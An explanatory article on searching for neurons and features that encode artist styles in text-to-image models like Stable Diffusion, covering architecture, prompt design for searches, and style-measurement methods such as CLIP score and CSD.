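# Neurons that respond to artist styles in text-to-image models

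## How an artist's name shapes a generated picture

A text-to-image model is a neural network that turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. If the prompt names a painter, the picture usually takes on some of that painter's style. For example, adding "Van Gogh" to a prompt for a plain house produces a house painted in heavy, visible brushstrokes. Researchers have looked inside these models for individual components that respond when a prompt names an artist or a style, and have switched them off to see whether the style disappears. Researchers call these components concept neurons, skilled neurons or style features; "style-transfer neuron" is not an established term.

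One practical reason to study this is that artists may ask a model's owner to delete their style, as Basu, Rezaei and colleagues point out in *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2024). A small edit in the right place would take far less computation than retraining the model. Other researchers want finer control over the pictures or want to understand how the model works.

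The search requires the model's weights, the numbers set by training, because the researcher must record and change values during the computation. Closed generators do not give that access. For example, users of ChatGPT Images 2.0, which OpenAI released in April 2026 according to *Level-of-Token Diffusion* (2026), can only send a prompt and receive a picture. Nearly all of the research therefore concerns models whose weights anyone can download.

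### From prompt to picture in Stable Diffusion 1.5

Stable Diffusion 1.5, a text-to-image model from 2022, uses latent diffusion, a design that Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues introduced in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021). A text encoder converts the prompt into numbers, a network called the U-Net removes noise step by step, and a decoder produces the pixels. According to the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), the U-Net has about 860 million parameters and the text encoder has 123 million.

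Given the prompt "a house in the style of Van Gogh", which Basu and colleagues also use, a tokenizer splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and pads the list to a fixed length of 77. The text encoder then converts each of the 77 positions into a vector of 768 numbers, as Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion with 🧨 Diffusers* (2022) explains. The encoder comes from CLIP, a separate model that links pictures with captions. Stable Diffusion's developers used the pretrained encoder without changing its weights.

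CLIP's text encoder uses causal attention, so the vector at each position depends only on the tokens up to and including that position. Replacing "Van Gogh" with "Monet" in "a house in the style of Van Gogh" changes only the vectors from the name onwards, including those for the padding at the end. The information that makes the picture look like a Van Gogh rather than a Monet must therefore enter the U-Net through these later positions.

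The U-Net works on a compressed version of the picture, called the latent, rather than on pixels. For a picture of 512 × 512 pixels, the latent is a grid of 64 × 64 positions with four numbers each, which is 48 times fewer numbers than the pixels need. Generation starts from a latent of random noise. At each denoising step, the U-Net takes in the current latent, the step number and the encoded prompt, and predicts the noise in the latent. An algorithm called the scheduler uses this prediction to compute a slightly cleaner latent. After about 50 steps, the decoder converts the final latent into pixels in a single pass. The decoder never receives the prompt, so the style must already be in the latent.

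Training gives the U-Net this ability by minimising

L = E ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, c)‖²

where z_t is the latent of a training picture with noise ε mixed in, t is the step, which determines how much noise there is, c is the encoded caption and ε_θ is the U-Net's prediction. The objective has no term for style. An artist's name comes to have an effect only because it improves the prediction for pictures whose captions contain it, and nothing in the objective requires the network to keep that effect in one place.

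The text enters the U-Net through its cross-attention layers. The U-Net shrinks the latent through a series of blocks and then enlarges it again, and the configuration in Hugging Face's *sd v1 5 unet* shows cross-attention in three of the four blocks on the way down and three of the four on the way up. Let φ stand for the layer's current picture vectors, one row per position in the grid. With c as the encoded prompt, one row per text position, a cross-attention layer computes

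Q = φW_Q,  K = cW_K,  V = cW_V

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

The W matrices are learned weights and d is the length of a query vector. The rows of Q are the queries, one for each position in the picture. The rows of K and V are the keys and values, one of each for every text position. For a patch of sky above the house, the layer compares the patch's query with all 77 keys, and the softmax turns the results into positive weights that sum to 1. The patch's output is the weighted average of the 77 values. Roughly, the key of "Gogh" determines where in the picture the word has an effect, and its value determines what the effect is. But because the weights sum to 1, changing one word's key also changes how much every other word contributes at that position.

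In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the encoded prompt, W_K and W_V stay the same through all 50 steps, so the keys and values for a given prompt don't depend on the step or the starting noise. This matters for the search because a researcher can compute the keys and values without generating a picture. The queries change from step to step, and the attention weights change with them.

A feed-forward layer follows the cross-attention. It processes each position of the picture separately, multiplying the position's vector by one matrix, applying a nonlinear function, and multiplying the result by a second matrix. The artist's name affects this layer only through what the cross-attention layers have already added to the vector. Because of the nonlinear function, the layer can respond to combinations, such as information from "Van Gogh" and information about a sky at the same position. Activations in the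 feed-forward layers vary with the position, the step and the starting noise, so measuring them requires running the model.

In practice the scheduler does not use the U-Net's prediction as it stands. With classifier-free guidance, the U-Net runs twice at each step, once with the prompt and once with an empty one, and the difference between the two predictions is then exaggerated by a factor s:

ε̂ = ε_θ(z_t, t, ∅) + s · (ε_θ(z_t, t, c) − ε_θ(z_t, t, ∅))

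Hugging Face gives 7.5 as the default for s, while s = 1 amounts to no guidance. The empty prompt works because the developers left out the text for 10% of the examples in the last stage of training, according to Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card*. Guidance strengthens an artist's style along with everything else in the prompt, and it magnifies interventions too. If switching off a component changes the prompted prediction by δ and leaves the other one alone, the guided prediction changes by 7.5δ. (Papers do not all put guidance on the same scale. Basu and colleagues write the formula with a factor α that equals s − 1, so that 7.5 here corresponds to 6.5 there.)

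The starting noise comes from a random number generator, which starts from a number called the seed. The same prompt, settings and seed give the same picture every time. Hugging Face's post shows how much of a picture the noise determines. With the seed fixed, cutting the number of steps from 50 to 15 spoils the details of an astronaut and his horse but leaves the overall structure in place. Researchers can therefore use a fixed seed as an experimental control. If they generate the house twice from the same noise, with a component on and then off, the noise cannot explain the difference between the two pictures. One seed may still give an unusual result, so a single pair of pictures proves little.

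### How newer models take in the prompt

Podell, English and colleagues kept this basic design in *SDXL* (2023) but made the U-Net three times larger and added a second text encoder. Many later models replace the U-Net with a diffusion transformer, which treats patches of the latent as tokens and passes them through a long stack of similar blocks.

Diffusion transformers differ in how they take in the prompt. Zarei, Basu and colleagues compare three of them in *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers* (2025). PixArt-α still uses cross-attention, but its text encoder is the language model T5 instead of CLIP. SANA uses a different, small language model. FLUX processes the prompt in a separate branch alongside the picture and combines the two in shared attention layers.

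The change of encoder affects how the Van Gogh prompt is encoded. T5's attention is bidirectional, so the vector at each position depends on the tokens both before and after it, and changing the artist's name can also change the vector for "house". Basu and colleagues' editing method, which rewrites the effect of the subject's last token, failed on DeepFloyd, a U-Net model with a T5 encoder. They attributed the failure to the information that T5 leaves in other tokens.

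FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5 go further and drop the one-way traffic from text to picture. Both use the multimodal diffusion transformer, or MM-DiT, the architecture of *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024), the paper behind Stable Diffusion 3. In its joint attention, as *TIDE* (2026) sets out, text tokens (T) and image tokens (I) have their own projection matrices, and the model then places the results end to end:

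Q = [Q_T ; Q_I],  K = [K_T ; K_I],  V = [V_T ; V_I]

The attention formula is the same as before, but every token now attends to every other, so "Gogh" and a patch of sky draw on each other. The text vectors change from block to block and from one denoising step to the next, and the partly generated picture affects them. The keys and values for an artist's name are constant in Stable Diffusion 1.5, but here they vary after the first blocks.

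*DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) describes the layout of FLUX.1. The model begins with 19 double-stream blocks, in which text and image have separate weights, including separate feed-forward layers, and interact only through joint attention. The next 38 blocks are single-stream and process text and image together. At 512 × 512 pixels, the model has 1,024 image positions and 512 text positions. Stable Diffusion 3.5 medium has 24 blocks, all double-stream, and 13 of them contain an extra attention layer for the image alone.

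Besides the T5 vectors, FLUX.1 computes one pooled CLIP vector for the whole prompt. This vector and the denoising step together set how activations are scaled and shifted in the double-stream blocks. An artist's name can therefore affect the picture without passing through the text tokens, and a search that looks only at attention to the name's tokens would miss this effect.

Open models newer than FLUX.1 include Qwen-Image and Z-Image, which are cited in two 2026 papers, *Asuka-FM* and *Flat Features, Detailed Images?*. Z-Image is a single-stream diffusion transformer. Qwen-Image takes its text vectors from a vision-language model, a language model that also accepts pictures, according to *DiTailed* (2026). The newest text-to-image models include i1, which its developers present as a fully open recipe, and MiniT2I, a deliberately minimal baseline. Stable Diffusion 1.5 is thus several generations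 old, and a result about its cross-attention layers may not apply to a model without them.

### What a search can look for

A unit is any single component that a researcher can measure or switch off. The most familiar unit is the neuron, one coordinate of a layer's activation vector. In the widest cross-attention layers of Stable Diffusion 1.5, the key matrix W turns a text vector c of 768 numbers into a vector z = cW of 1,280 numbers. Each of these 1,280 numbers is the activation of one neuron, z_k = Σ_j c_j W_jk.

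Some papers use "neuron" for a single entry W_jk of the matrix. That entry is a connection from coordinate j of the input to coordinate k of the output, so "weight neuron" is a clearer name for it. The same key matrix has 1,280 neurons but 983,040 weight neurons, and switching off one neuron disables 768 connections.

Attention heads are much bigger units than neurons. Each head is one of several smaller copies of the attention formula that an attention layer runs side by side, each with its own matrices. Zarei and colleagues write the total contribution of text token j to image token i as Σ_h a_ij^h v_j^h W_O^h, where h runs over the heads, a is the attention weight, v is the value vector, and W_O is a matrix that maps the head's result back into the picture's vector. Switching off a head removes its term from the sum.

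A feature is a direction in activation space, meaning a fixed pattern across neurons that can be present more or less strongly. Researchers find features by training a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Mazur and colleagues note that such a feature typically combines many neurons.

A feature need not coincide with a single neuron. For example, a layer with two neurons could represent Van Gogh's style by the direction (0.6, 0.8) and Monet's by (0.8, −0.6). The directions are at right angles, so neither style affects the measured strength of the other. A style's strength is the dot product of the activation vector and the style's direction. In this example, each style has strength 5 when the prompt names its artist.

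| Case | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Van Gogh strength | Monet strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh prompt | 3 | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| Monet prompt | 4 | −3 | 0 | 5 |
| Van Gogh prompt, neuron 2 off | 3 | 0 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| Monet prompt, neuron 2 off | 4 | 0 | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| Van Gogh prompt, Van Gogh direction removed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Monet prompt, Van Gogh direction removed | 4 | −3 | 0 | 5 |

Neuron 2 is at 4 for Van Gogh and −3 for Monet, a much wider gap than neuron 1 shows, so a ranking by difference would put it first. But switching it off leaves more than a third of the Van Gogh strength in place, adds some Monet, and damages the Monet prompt. Removing the Van Gogh direction instead takes out the Van Gogh style and leaves Monet alone. If the layer had used the direction (0, 1) for Van Gogh, neuron 2 would have carried the style by itself, and nothing in the architecture rules that out. Real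 layers are also harder than this toy example, since they may hold more features than they have neurons (superposition). In that case the directions cannot all be at right angles, and removing even the correct one disturbs others.

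## What a style neuron would have to do, and the prompts that test it

Calling neuron 2 in the example above a "Van Gogh neuron" could mean at least five things, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Meaning | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Response | The unit's activation changes when the prompt names the artist | The activations look the same with and without the name |
| Selectivity | The unit responds more to this artist than to other artists and to paintings in general | Another artist's name, or just "a painting", produces the same activation |
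| Generality | The unit does so whatever the subject | The difference disappears for some subjects, such as those the artist never painted |
| Removal | Switching the unit off removes the style and spares the rest of the picture | The style stays, or the whole picture falls apart |
| Addition | Switching the unit on adds the style when the prompt doesn't name the artist | The picture stays the same or changes in some other way |

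A researcher can test response, selectivity and generality by recording activations alone. Removal and addition are causal claims, so to test them the researcher has to change the activation during generation and look at the resulting picture.

The claims become more demanding from top to bottom, but a unit can pass a later test and fail an earlier one. For example, switching off a unit that turns photographs into paintings of any kind would remove Van Gogh's brushstrokes from the house, but it would also remove Monet's from a garden. The unit would pass the removal test for Van Gogh without being selective for him, so a removal test has to include pictures in other styles.

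An intervention that has no effect can also mislead. If two units both contribute to a style and each can produce it alone, switching off either one changes nothing. This result shows that the style doesn't depend on that one unit, but the unit may still contribute to it.

### GAN Dissection and CLIP's multimodal neurons

*GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) distinguished between a unit responding to something in an image and causing it to appear. It studied generative adversarial networks (GANs), an earlier kind of image generator that turns a random vector into a picture in a single pass. These GANs took no prompt, and each produced one type of scene, such as churches or dining rooms. The units were channels of a convolutional layer, and each channel has a value at every position of a grid.

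To find out what a unit responded to, Bau and colleagues enlarged its grid of activations to the size of the picture and kept the positions above a threshold. They compared this region with the one that a separate segmentation model had labelled as, for example, a table. The score was the intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the two regions share divided by the total area they cover. One unit in the dining-room generator matched tables of many colours and shapes with an IoU of 0.34. But 31 of the 512 units in its layer matched tables or parts of tables, so the concept did not belong to a single unit.

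A unit that correlates with an object may not cause it, so the researchers also intervened. They forced a set of units to zero (ablation) or to a fixed high value (insertion) and computed the average causal effect

δ = E[s_c(x_i)] − E[s_c(x_a)]

where s_c marks the pixels that show object c, x_i is the picture after insertion and x_a is the picture after ablation. Objects tended to depend on several units, so Bau and colleagues searched for sets of 20. Switching off such a set erased most of the people, curtains or windows from pictures of conference rooms. Tables and chairs only became smaller or sparser. Switching on 20 door units produced doors on buildings, each in a size and material that suited the building, but no doors in the sky or on trees. An addition test for a style could fail in the same way, for example if a unit worked on landscapes and not on portraits.

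They also compared their chosen units with random ones, using the Fréchet Inception Distance, which is lower when generated pictures resemble real ones more closely. Switching off 20 units that caused visible flaws in the pictures improved the distance from 43.16 to 27.14, while switching off 20 random units left it at 43.17. A removal test for style needs the same comparison, because switching off units could remove the style just by damaging the picture.

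The labels in this work covered objects, their parts and materials, but not artists' styles. A segmentation model can't outline Van Gogh's style as it can a table, so testing whether a neuron responds to that style requires a different measurement.

The idea that a single neuron might respond to style has a clearer origin in CLIP. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) describes neurons in the image-processing half of CLIP that respond to the same subject in photographs, drawings and pictures of its written name. One responds to photographs of people dressed as Spider-Man, to comic-book drawings of him and to an image of the word "spider". The researchers sorted the neurons into families, one of which is "art style neurons". OpenAI's announcement of the findings, *Multimodal neurons*, lists neurons 75, 587 and 122 as examples of this family.

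These neurons differ from a Van Gogh neuron in an image generator. Goh and colleagues define the family by how an image "might be drawn, rendered, or photographed", which describes broad techniques rather than individual artists. Stable Diffusion reads its prompts with CLIP's text encoder, which this study did not examine. People chose the labels by hand after looking at hundreds of images and other stimuli that activated each neuron, which is evidence that the neurons respond to what the labels describe. Goh and colleagues tested a Donald Trump neuron more thoroughly, hand-labelling about 650 images across its range of activation. Over 90% of the images that activated it by more than 30 standard deviations were related to Trump, while pictures of Mike Pence activated it more weakly. Their detailed studies covered neurons for people, emotions and regions, but not those for art styles.

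Not every concept that a model can recognise has its own neuron. CLIP often recognises photographs taken in San Francisco, but OpenAI found no San Francisco neuron and suspected that the information might be encoded as a direction in the combined activations of many neurons.

*Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (2023) added a causal test in a different type of model, where changing such neurons removed concepts from image captions. That model produced text, so the result does not show that a neuron can control the style of a picture.

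### How the contrast prompt decides what a search finds

A unit's label can depend on which examples a researcher looks at. In one case from *GAN Dissection*, people who saw a unit's 20 most strongly activating pictures labeled it a sofa unit. The automatic method used 1,000 pictures and labeled it a ceiling unit, because ceilings activated it in many of the other pictures.

To find style neurons in a text-to-image model, a researcher usually compares each unit's activation for a prompt that names the artist with its activation for a contrast prompt, then ranks units by the difference. A unit can rank high by responding to any difference between the two prompts. The table gives invented activations for five units. Its last three columns are for prompts that add "in the style of" and an artist's name to "a painting of a cat".

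| What the unit responds to | "a cat" | "a painting of a cat" | Van Gogh | Monet | Dürer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paint | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Any artist's name | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Loose brushwork | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Van Gogh alone | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Everything except Monet | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

If the contrast is "a cat", the first four units all show a difference of 4, so the ranking can't separate the Van Gogh unit from the paint unit. Using "a painting of a cat" eliminates the paint unit. Using Monet also eliminates the unit for artists' names, but it hides the brushwork unit, even though loose brushwork is part of Van Gogh's style. It also brings in a unit that is unrelated to Van Gogh and is simply less active for Monet.

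Averaging over several other artists helps. Against the mean of Monet and Dürer, the Van Gogh unit scores 4, while the brushwork unit and the "everything except Monet" unit each score 2. Against the mean of 20 other artists, the "everything except Monet" unit scores only 0.2, while the brushwork unit's score depends on how many of the 20 paint loosely. A contrast between artists therefore finds what is distinctive about Van Gogh, which may be only part of what makes a picture look like his.

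Basu and colleagues used different contrasts to search for layers and for neurons. To find layers, they replaced "in the style of Van Gogh" with "in the style of painting", which keeps the medium roughly constant. To find neurons, they took 57 prompts written for six artists, put each artist's name into all of them, and compared the results with versions that had no name. A strength of this comparison is that the subjects stay the same, but it doesn't include a second artist. A high rank is therefore evidence that a neuron responds to an artist, but it doesn't show whether the neuron responds selectively to that artist.

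The prompts for neurons also control for the medium unevenly. Most of the prompts for Van Gogh or Monet contain "painting" or "painted", and that word remains when the artist's name is removed. Nine of the ten for the contemporary painter Jeremy Mann never mention paint. Without his name, a prompt for a city skyline at sunset could also describe a photograph, so a neuron that responds to paint in general, rather than to his style, could rank highly.

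Another problem is that at least eight of the ten Dalí prompts contain the title of a real work, such as "the persistence of memory" or "galatea of the spheres". The title may still evoke Dalí after his name is removed, making the measured difference too small. When the name is included, the model may reproduce a painting it has memorised instead of applying a style to a new subject.

### A grid of artists, subjects and seeds

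A more thorough design combines every artist with every subject, and repeats each combination with several seeds where the activation depends on the starting noise. Let z_k(a, s, r) be the activation of unit k for artist a, subject s and seed r. The unit's preference for artist a on subject s is

D_k(a, s) = mean over r of [z_k(a, s, r) − mean over a′ ≠ a of z_k(a′, s, r)]

Selectivity requires a high average D over the subjects, while generality requires a high D for each subject. Suppose there are ten subjects, including five landscapes. A unit with D = 8 for the landscapes and 0 for the rest has the same average as a unit with D = 4 for all ten, but only the second meets the requirement for generality. For the keys and values in Stable Diffusion 1.5, the seed drops out of the formula.

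Extra rows can then rule out particular alternative explanations for a high activation. For example, the prompt of interest might be "a painting of a cat in the style of Van Gogh".

| Extra row | Example | Confound it removes |
|---|---|---|
| No artist | "a painting of a cat" | The medium |
| Invented name | "a painting of a cat in the style of Van Dorrel" | The name token, including the word "Van" |
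| Unusual subject | "a painting of a laptop in the style of Van Gogh" | The artist's usual subjects |
| Usual subject, no name | "a painting of sunflowers in a vase" | The artist's usual subjects |
| Title, no name | "a painting of the starry night" | Famous titles |
| Description, no name | "a painting of a cat in thick, swirling strokes" | The name as opposed to the look |

If the unit is as active for "Van Dorrel" as for "Van Gogh", it responds to a type of name. If it is active for the sunflowers, it may respond to what Van Gogh painted rather than how he painted it. A unit that passes the other tests but does not respond to the description may still trigger the style, but it responds to the artist's name and not to the look in general. Names differ in length, so a fair comparison uses the activation at the last token of each name, not at a fixed position in the prompt.

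*Identifying Prompted Artist Names from Generated Images* (Su, Shechtman and colleagues, 2025) uses a grid of artists and prompts built to test whether software can tell from a picture which artist the prompt named, rather than to study neurons. The grid combines 110 artists' names with 500 simple prompts and 1,000 longer ones adapted from real users, with at least two seeds for each combination. Including other subsets, the dataset has 1.95 million pictures.

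They also generated pictures from the same prompts and seeds without the name, and used CLIP to measure how similar the two pictures in each pair were. Lower similarity means the name changed the picture more.

| Model | Simple prompts | Complex prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.520 | 0.643 |
| SDXL | 0.571 | 0.738 |
| PixArt-Σ | 0.632 | 0.816 |

In all three models, the artist's name had less effect in complex prompts, where other words also describe the look of the picture. Simple prompts will therefore give the clearest signal in a search for style neurons, and complex ones will be a harder test of whether the neurons generalize. But the simple prompts start with "A picture of", so some of the change may come from the switch to a painting rather than from the particular artist.

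Su and colleagues also tried Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX but left them out of the benchmark because artists' names often had little or no effect on the style of the pictures, even in simple prompts. They suggest that the developers may have filtered the training data, and that these models may still produce a style if the prompt describes it. A unit in a newer model could therefore respond strongly to "Van Gogh" even though the picture has no Van Gogh style to remove, so researchers should first check that the name changes the picture's style.

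### What an artist's name changes besides style

Even a careful grid assumes that style and content are separable, and an artist's name often changes both. Witteveen and Andrews (2022), in *Investigating Prompt Engineering in Diffusion Models*, generated more than 15,000 pictures with Stable Diffusion, keeping the seed fixed while they changed the prompt. On one measure, average similarity to the original picture was 0.465 after adding an artist's name, 0.512 after adding a noun and 0.664 after adding a descriptive word. On a second measure, nouns changed the picture slightly more than artists' names did (0.513 for nouns, 0.530 for artists). On both measures, the effect of adding an artist's name was closer to that of adding a noun than to that of adding a descriptive word.

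Witteveen and Andrews also looked at portraits of "a beautiful woman" in the styles of many artists. The artist's name could change the medium, for example from photograph to oil paint or watercolour, as well as the palette and often the sitter's apparent race. They report this as an impression and give no count. It is still a reason not to rely on portraits, because a unit that responds to a certain type of face could be mistaken for a style unit. Prompts for teapots and bridges avoid this problem.

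Ferrara, Picascia and Rocchetti (2025), in *The Cow of Rembrandt*, measured where in the picture the words for content and style have their influence. They combined 80 objects with 23 artists and 27 art movements in four prompt templates, and generated 16,000 pictures with SDXL. For each word, they enlarged the cross-attention weights to the size of the picture and added them up over layers, heads and denoising steps. The result is a heatmap of the positions that draw most on that word. They turned each heatmap into a region by applying a threshold and calculated the IoU of the content region and the style region. Their main measure was

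Δ = mIoU_B − IoU_CS

where IoU_CS is the overlap between content and style, and mIoU_B is the average overlap of either one with the other words in the prompt. A positive Δ means that content and style overlap less than other pairs of words do.

Δ was positive on average. The two overlaps differed by about 0.64 standard deviations, and the difference was statistically significant at every threshold. In a picture of a giraffe in the style of Analytical Cubism, for example, most of the weight for "giraffe" was on the animal, and the weight for the style was on the rest of the picture. Δ varied widely between artists. It was 0.35 for Dürer and 0.27 for Monet, but only 0.12 for Van Gogh, the standard example in this field. Rembrandt was the only artist with a negative average, at −0.07, but the standard deviation was 0.17, so this average is a poor guide to any single picture. When the prompt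 asked for a cow in Rembrandt's style, the model generated a cow wearing clothes, and part of the style region was on the clothes. The picture of a carrot in the style of Raphael Kirchner, who mostly painted women, included a woman beside the carrot.

The prompt "person" with Rembrandt was an exception because its Δ was positive. Ferrara and colleagues suggest that Rembrandt's many self-portraits led the model to link his name with faces. That explanation is hard to follow, because a link with faces should increase the overlap with "person", not reduce it.

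The heatmaps are also limited evidence that a model separates style from content. They show where a word has attention weight but not what it contributes there, which depends on its value vector. SDXL's text encoders are causal, so in "a giraffe in the Cubism style" the vector for "Cubism" contains information about the giraffe. If the style comes first, the vector for "giraffe" contains information about the style instead. The distribution of Δ was similar across the templates, so word order may matter little for the overall result. A style can also affect the whole image, including the giraffe, so regions that barely overlap could mean that the style word mainly shaped the background.

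The entanglement may partly reflect what people mean by style. *Does AI See like Art Historians?* (Limpijankit, Alshomary and colleagues, 2026) examined how vision-language models recognise styles such as Baroque and Cubism. The researchers broke the models' internal activations into recurring visual concepts. Some concerned form, such as palette, texture and lighting, while others concerned objects and scenes. For one engraving that a model classified as Northern Renaissance, the concepts included both dense cross-hatching and distressed figures among monsters. Six art historians judged most of the concepts relevant to the style, including those about content. Blurring the four image patches most strongly associated with a style also usually lowered the model's confidence in the right answer more than blurring four random patches did. However, these models recognise images rather than generate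 them, so their concepts may not match the units of a generator.

A researcher therefore has to decide before the search whether an artist's usual subjects count as part of the style. Suppose a unit responds to Kirchner's name and adds a woman to any picture. The unit carries part of his style if his subjects count, but it fails the removal test if only colour and line count, because switching it off removes the woman without changing the style.

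## Measuring whether a picture carries an artist's style

A removal or addition test needs a score for how much of the artist's style each picture has. This can be the CLIP score or come from a specialised style model called CSD, trained classifiers or human judgment. None fully separates an artist's style from the artist's usual subjects, and damage to a picture can lower a style score even if the style remains.

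### CLIP score

CLIP's image encoder E_I and text encoder E_T produce vectors of the same length. The CLIP score of a picture x and a text t is the cosine similarity of their vectors:

CLIP score = E_I(x) · E_T(t) / (‖E_I(x)‖ ‖E_T(t)‖)

To measure Van Gogh's style, researchers set t to "style of Van Gogh", which requires no training or example paintings. Even a good match scores far below 1, so a single score means little. Researchers therefore compare average scores before and after an ablation.

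CLIP learned from captions, which describe subjects as well as styles, so a picture of sunflowers may score higher for "style of Van Gogh" than a picture of a laptop with the same brushwork. Somepalli, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Style Similarity in Diffusion Models*, found a similar bias when they searched a large collection of art for the closest match to each generated picture. For a generated painting of a dog, CLIP often retrieved another dog in the wrong style. The study compared pictures with pictures rather than with text, but the CLIP score uses the same kind of image vector.

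CLIP's image vectors contain information about style. Somepalli and colleagues tested them on WikiArt, using 80,096 artworks by 1,119 artists. For 59.4% of the test pictures, the nearest match was by the same artist, compared with 0.09% by chance. But the CLIP score mixes style with everything else in the picture.

### Contrastive Style Descriptors

Somepalli and colleagues trained CLIP's image encoder further to produce Contrastive Style Descriptors (CSD), vectors that should be similar for pictures in the same style. They define style as the global characteristics that people associate with an artist or movement, including colour, brushstrokes, composition and perspective.

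For training data, they took 12 million captioned web pictures with high predicted aesthetic ratings and searched the captions for artists, media and movements. They dropped tags with more than 100,000 matches, which were mostly generic words such as "photograph", and merged near-duplicate pictures. The resulting dataset, LAION-Styles, has 511,921 pictures and 3,840 tags.

The training combines two objectives. One uses the tags. Let s_ij be the cosine similarity between the vectors of pictures i and j, and let ŝ_ij be 1 if the pictures share a tag and 0 if they don't. In its standard form, the loss for the pair is

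L_tag = −ŝ_ij log [exp(s_ij / τ) / Σ_k exp(s_ik / τ)]

where k runs over the other pictures in the batch and τ is a constant, here 0.1. The loss falls as pictures with a shared tag become more similar to each other than to the rest. A harbour and a haystack by Monet share a tag, so the network has to find something they have in common besides the subject.

The other objective needs no tags. The network receives two altered copies of the same picture and learns to give them similar vectors, which teaches it to ignore whatever the alterations change. Training for object recognition usually includes colour shifts and blurring, so the network learns to ignore colour and texture. Somepalli and colleagues left out those alterations and used flips, rotations and resizing instead. If Van Gogh's house is upside down in one copy, its colours and brushstrokes still help the network match the copies,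 but the layout no longer does. This only partly reduces the role of content, because both copies still show a house. The network probably learns to ignore the subject mostly from the tags.

The full loss is L_tag + 0.2 L_self, where L_self is the loss for the altered copies. On WikiArt, the smaller of two CSD models found a picture by the same artist 51.8% of the time when trained with tags alone, 49.1% with altered copies alone and 56.2% with both. The original CLIP encoder of that size scored 52.2%, so only training with both improved on CLIP. The larger CSD model scored 64.56%, compared with 59.4% for the larger CLIP model.

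CSD often confused Monet with Alfred Sisley and Gustave Loiseau, two other impressionists who painted many landscapes. Their styles are similar, but their subjects may also have contributed to the confusion, because a landscape helps predict the tag of an artist who mostly painted landscapes.

To score a generated picture, researchers average the CSD vectors of the artist's real paintings and take the dot product of this average with the picture's vector. After inspecting pictures for 96 artists from Stable Diffusion 2.1, Somepalli and colleagues suggested that a score below 0.5 means the style is absent and a score above 0.8 strongly indicates that it is present. These are rules of thumb, and scores between 0.5 and 0.8 are inconclusive. The method has some support, since the digital artist Greg Rutkowski scored low and the team learned only after completing the study that the model's training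 data reportedly excluded his work.

CSD scores also depend on the subject. Among artists whose style the model reproduced well, asking for a dog lowered the score more if the artist's paintings closely resembled one another (correlation 0.568). Somepalli and colleagues suggest that the model applies an artist's style to new subjects more easily if the artist painted varied ones. But the same pattern would appear if CSD gave pictures of dogs low scores simply because the artist never painted dogs. Before-and-after comparisons should therefore use the same subjects.

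If the prompt leaves out the subject, the model can reproduce a specific work by the artist. "A painting in the style of Warhol" always produced a version of his *Marilyn Diptych*, and the equivalent prompt for Gustav Klimt produced *The Kiss* with every seed tried. A high score for such a picture may only reflect memorisation.

### Recognising the artist named in the prompt

A classifier chooses a label from a list instead of giving a similarity score. Su and colleagues' benchmark for recognising artists named in a prompt tests generalisation to artists absent from training, more complex prompts, other generators and prompts with several artists. It has 110 artists, 100 for training and 10 held out.

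Some methods find the most similar picture in a labelled reference set and copy its label. Su and colleagues tried this with CSD, CLIP and DINOv2, a general-purpose image model. They also trained two classifiers on generated pictures. The first is an ordinary classifier with one output per artist, so it can't identify artists it wasn't trained on. The second, a prototypical network, learns to place each generated picture near the average CLIP vector of the artist's real works, so adding an artist only requires computing a new average. The table gives the percentage of SDXL pictures that each method labelled correctly.

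| Method | Seen artists, simple prompts | Seen artists, complex prompts | Held-out artists, simple prompts | Held-out artists, complex prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 1.0 | 1.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| DINOv2 | 28.7 | 14.1 | 37.2 | 16.4 |
| CLIP | 53.4 | 22.8 | 78.5 | 35.3 |
| CSD | 66.4 | 30.1 | 84.6 | 44.4 |
| Prototypical network | 74.9 | 40.3 | 75.5 | 57.7 |
| Ordinary classifier | 76.4 | 40.7 | n/a | n/a |

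The trained classifiers did best on seen artists. CSD, which was trained on real art, did best on held-out artists with simple prompts, where the style is more visible. The held-out test has only 10 possible answers instead of 100, so its higher scores don't mean new artists are easier to identify.

Performance also depended on the generator. On PixArt-Σ pictures of seen artists, the prototypical network scored 40.8% for simple prompts and 12.6% for complex ones. On pictures from Midjourney, a closed generator, it scored 56.8% on seen artists, compared with 34.4% for CSD, but only 16.8% on new artists, compared with 42.8% for CSD. Adding training pictures from more generators improved accuracy on those generators but not on an unseen one.

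Prompts with several artists were the hardest. Su and colleagues scored these with mean average precision, which is higher when a method ranks the correct artists nearer the top of its list, so the scores are not directly comparable with the accuracies above. For seen artists and simple prompts, the prototypical network scored 77.6 with two artists and 61.9 with three, compared with 37.9 and 25.0 for CSD. The prototypical network had an advantage because it was the only method trained on pictures prompted with several artists.

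The difficulty is partly that each added name changes the picture less than the one before. With simple prompts, the average CLIP similarity between SDXL pictures was 0.711 when comparing prompts naming one artist with prompts naming two, and 0.782 when comparing two with three. Both were higher than the similarity between pictures with no artist named and pictures with one. In a small test with pairs of artists, Somepalli and colleagues found that the style the model reproduced better usually dominated the picture. The picture may then contain little of the other artist's style for any method to detect.

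Recognising which artist a prompt named differs from recognising that painter's style. On SDXL pictures for seen artists, a prototypical network averaged 16.5% when trained on real art and 43.9% when trained on generated pictures. A classifier trained on generated pictures learns how a particular model imitates Van Gogh, which may differ from how Van Gogh painted.

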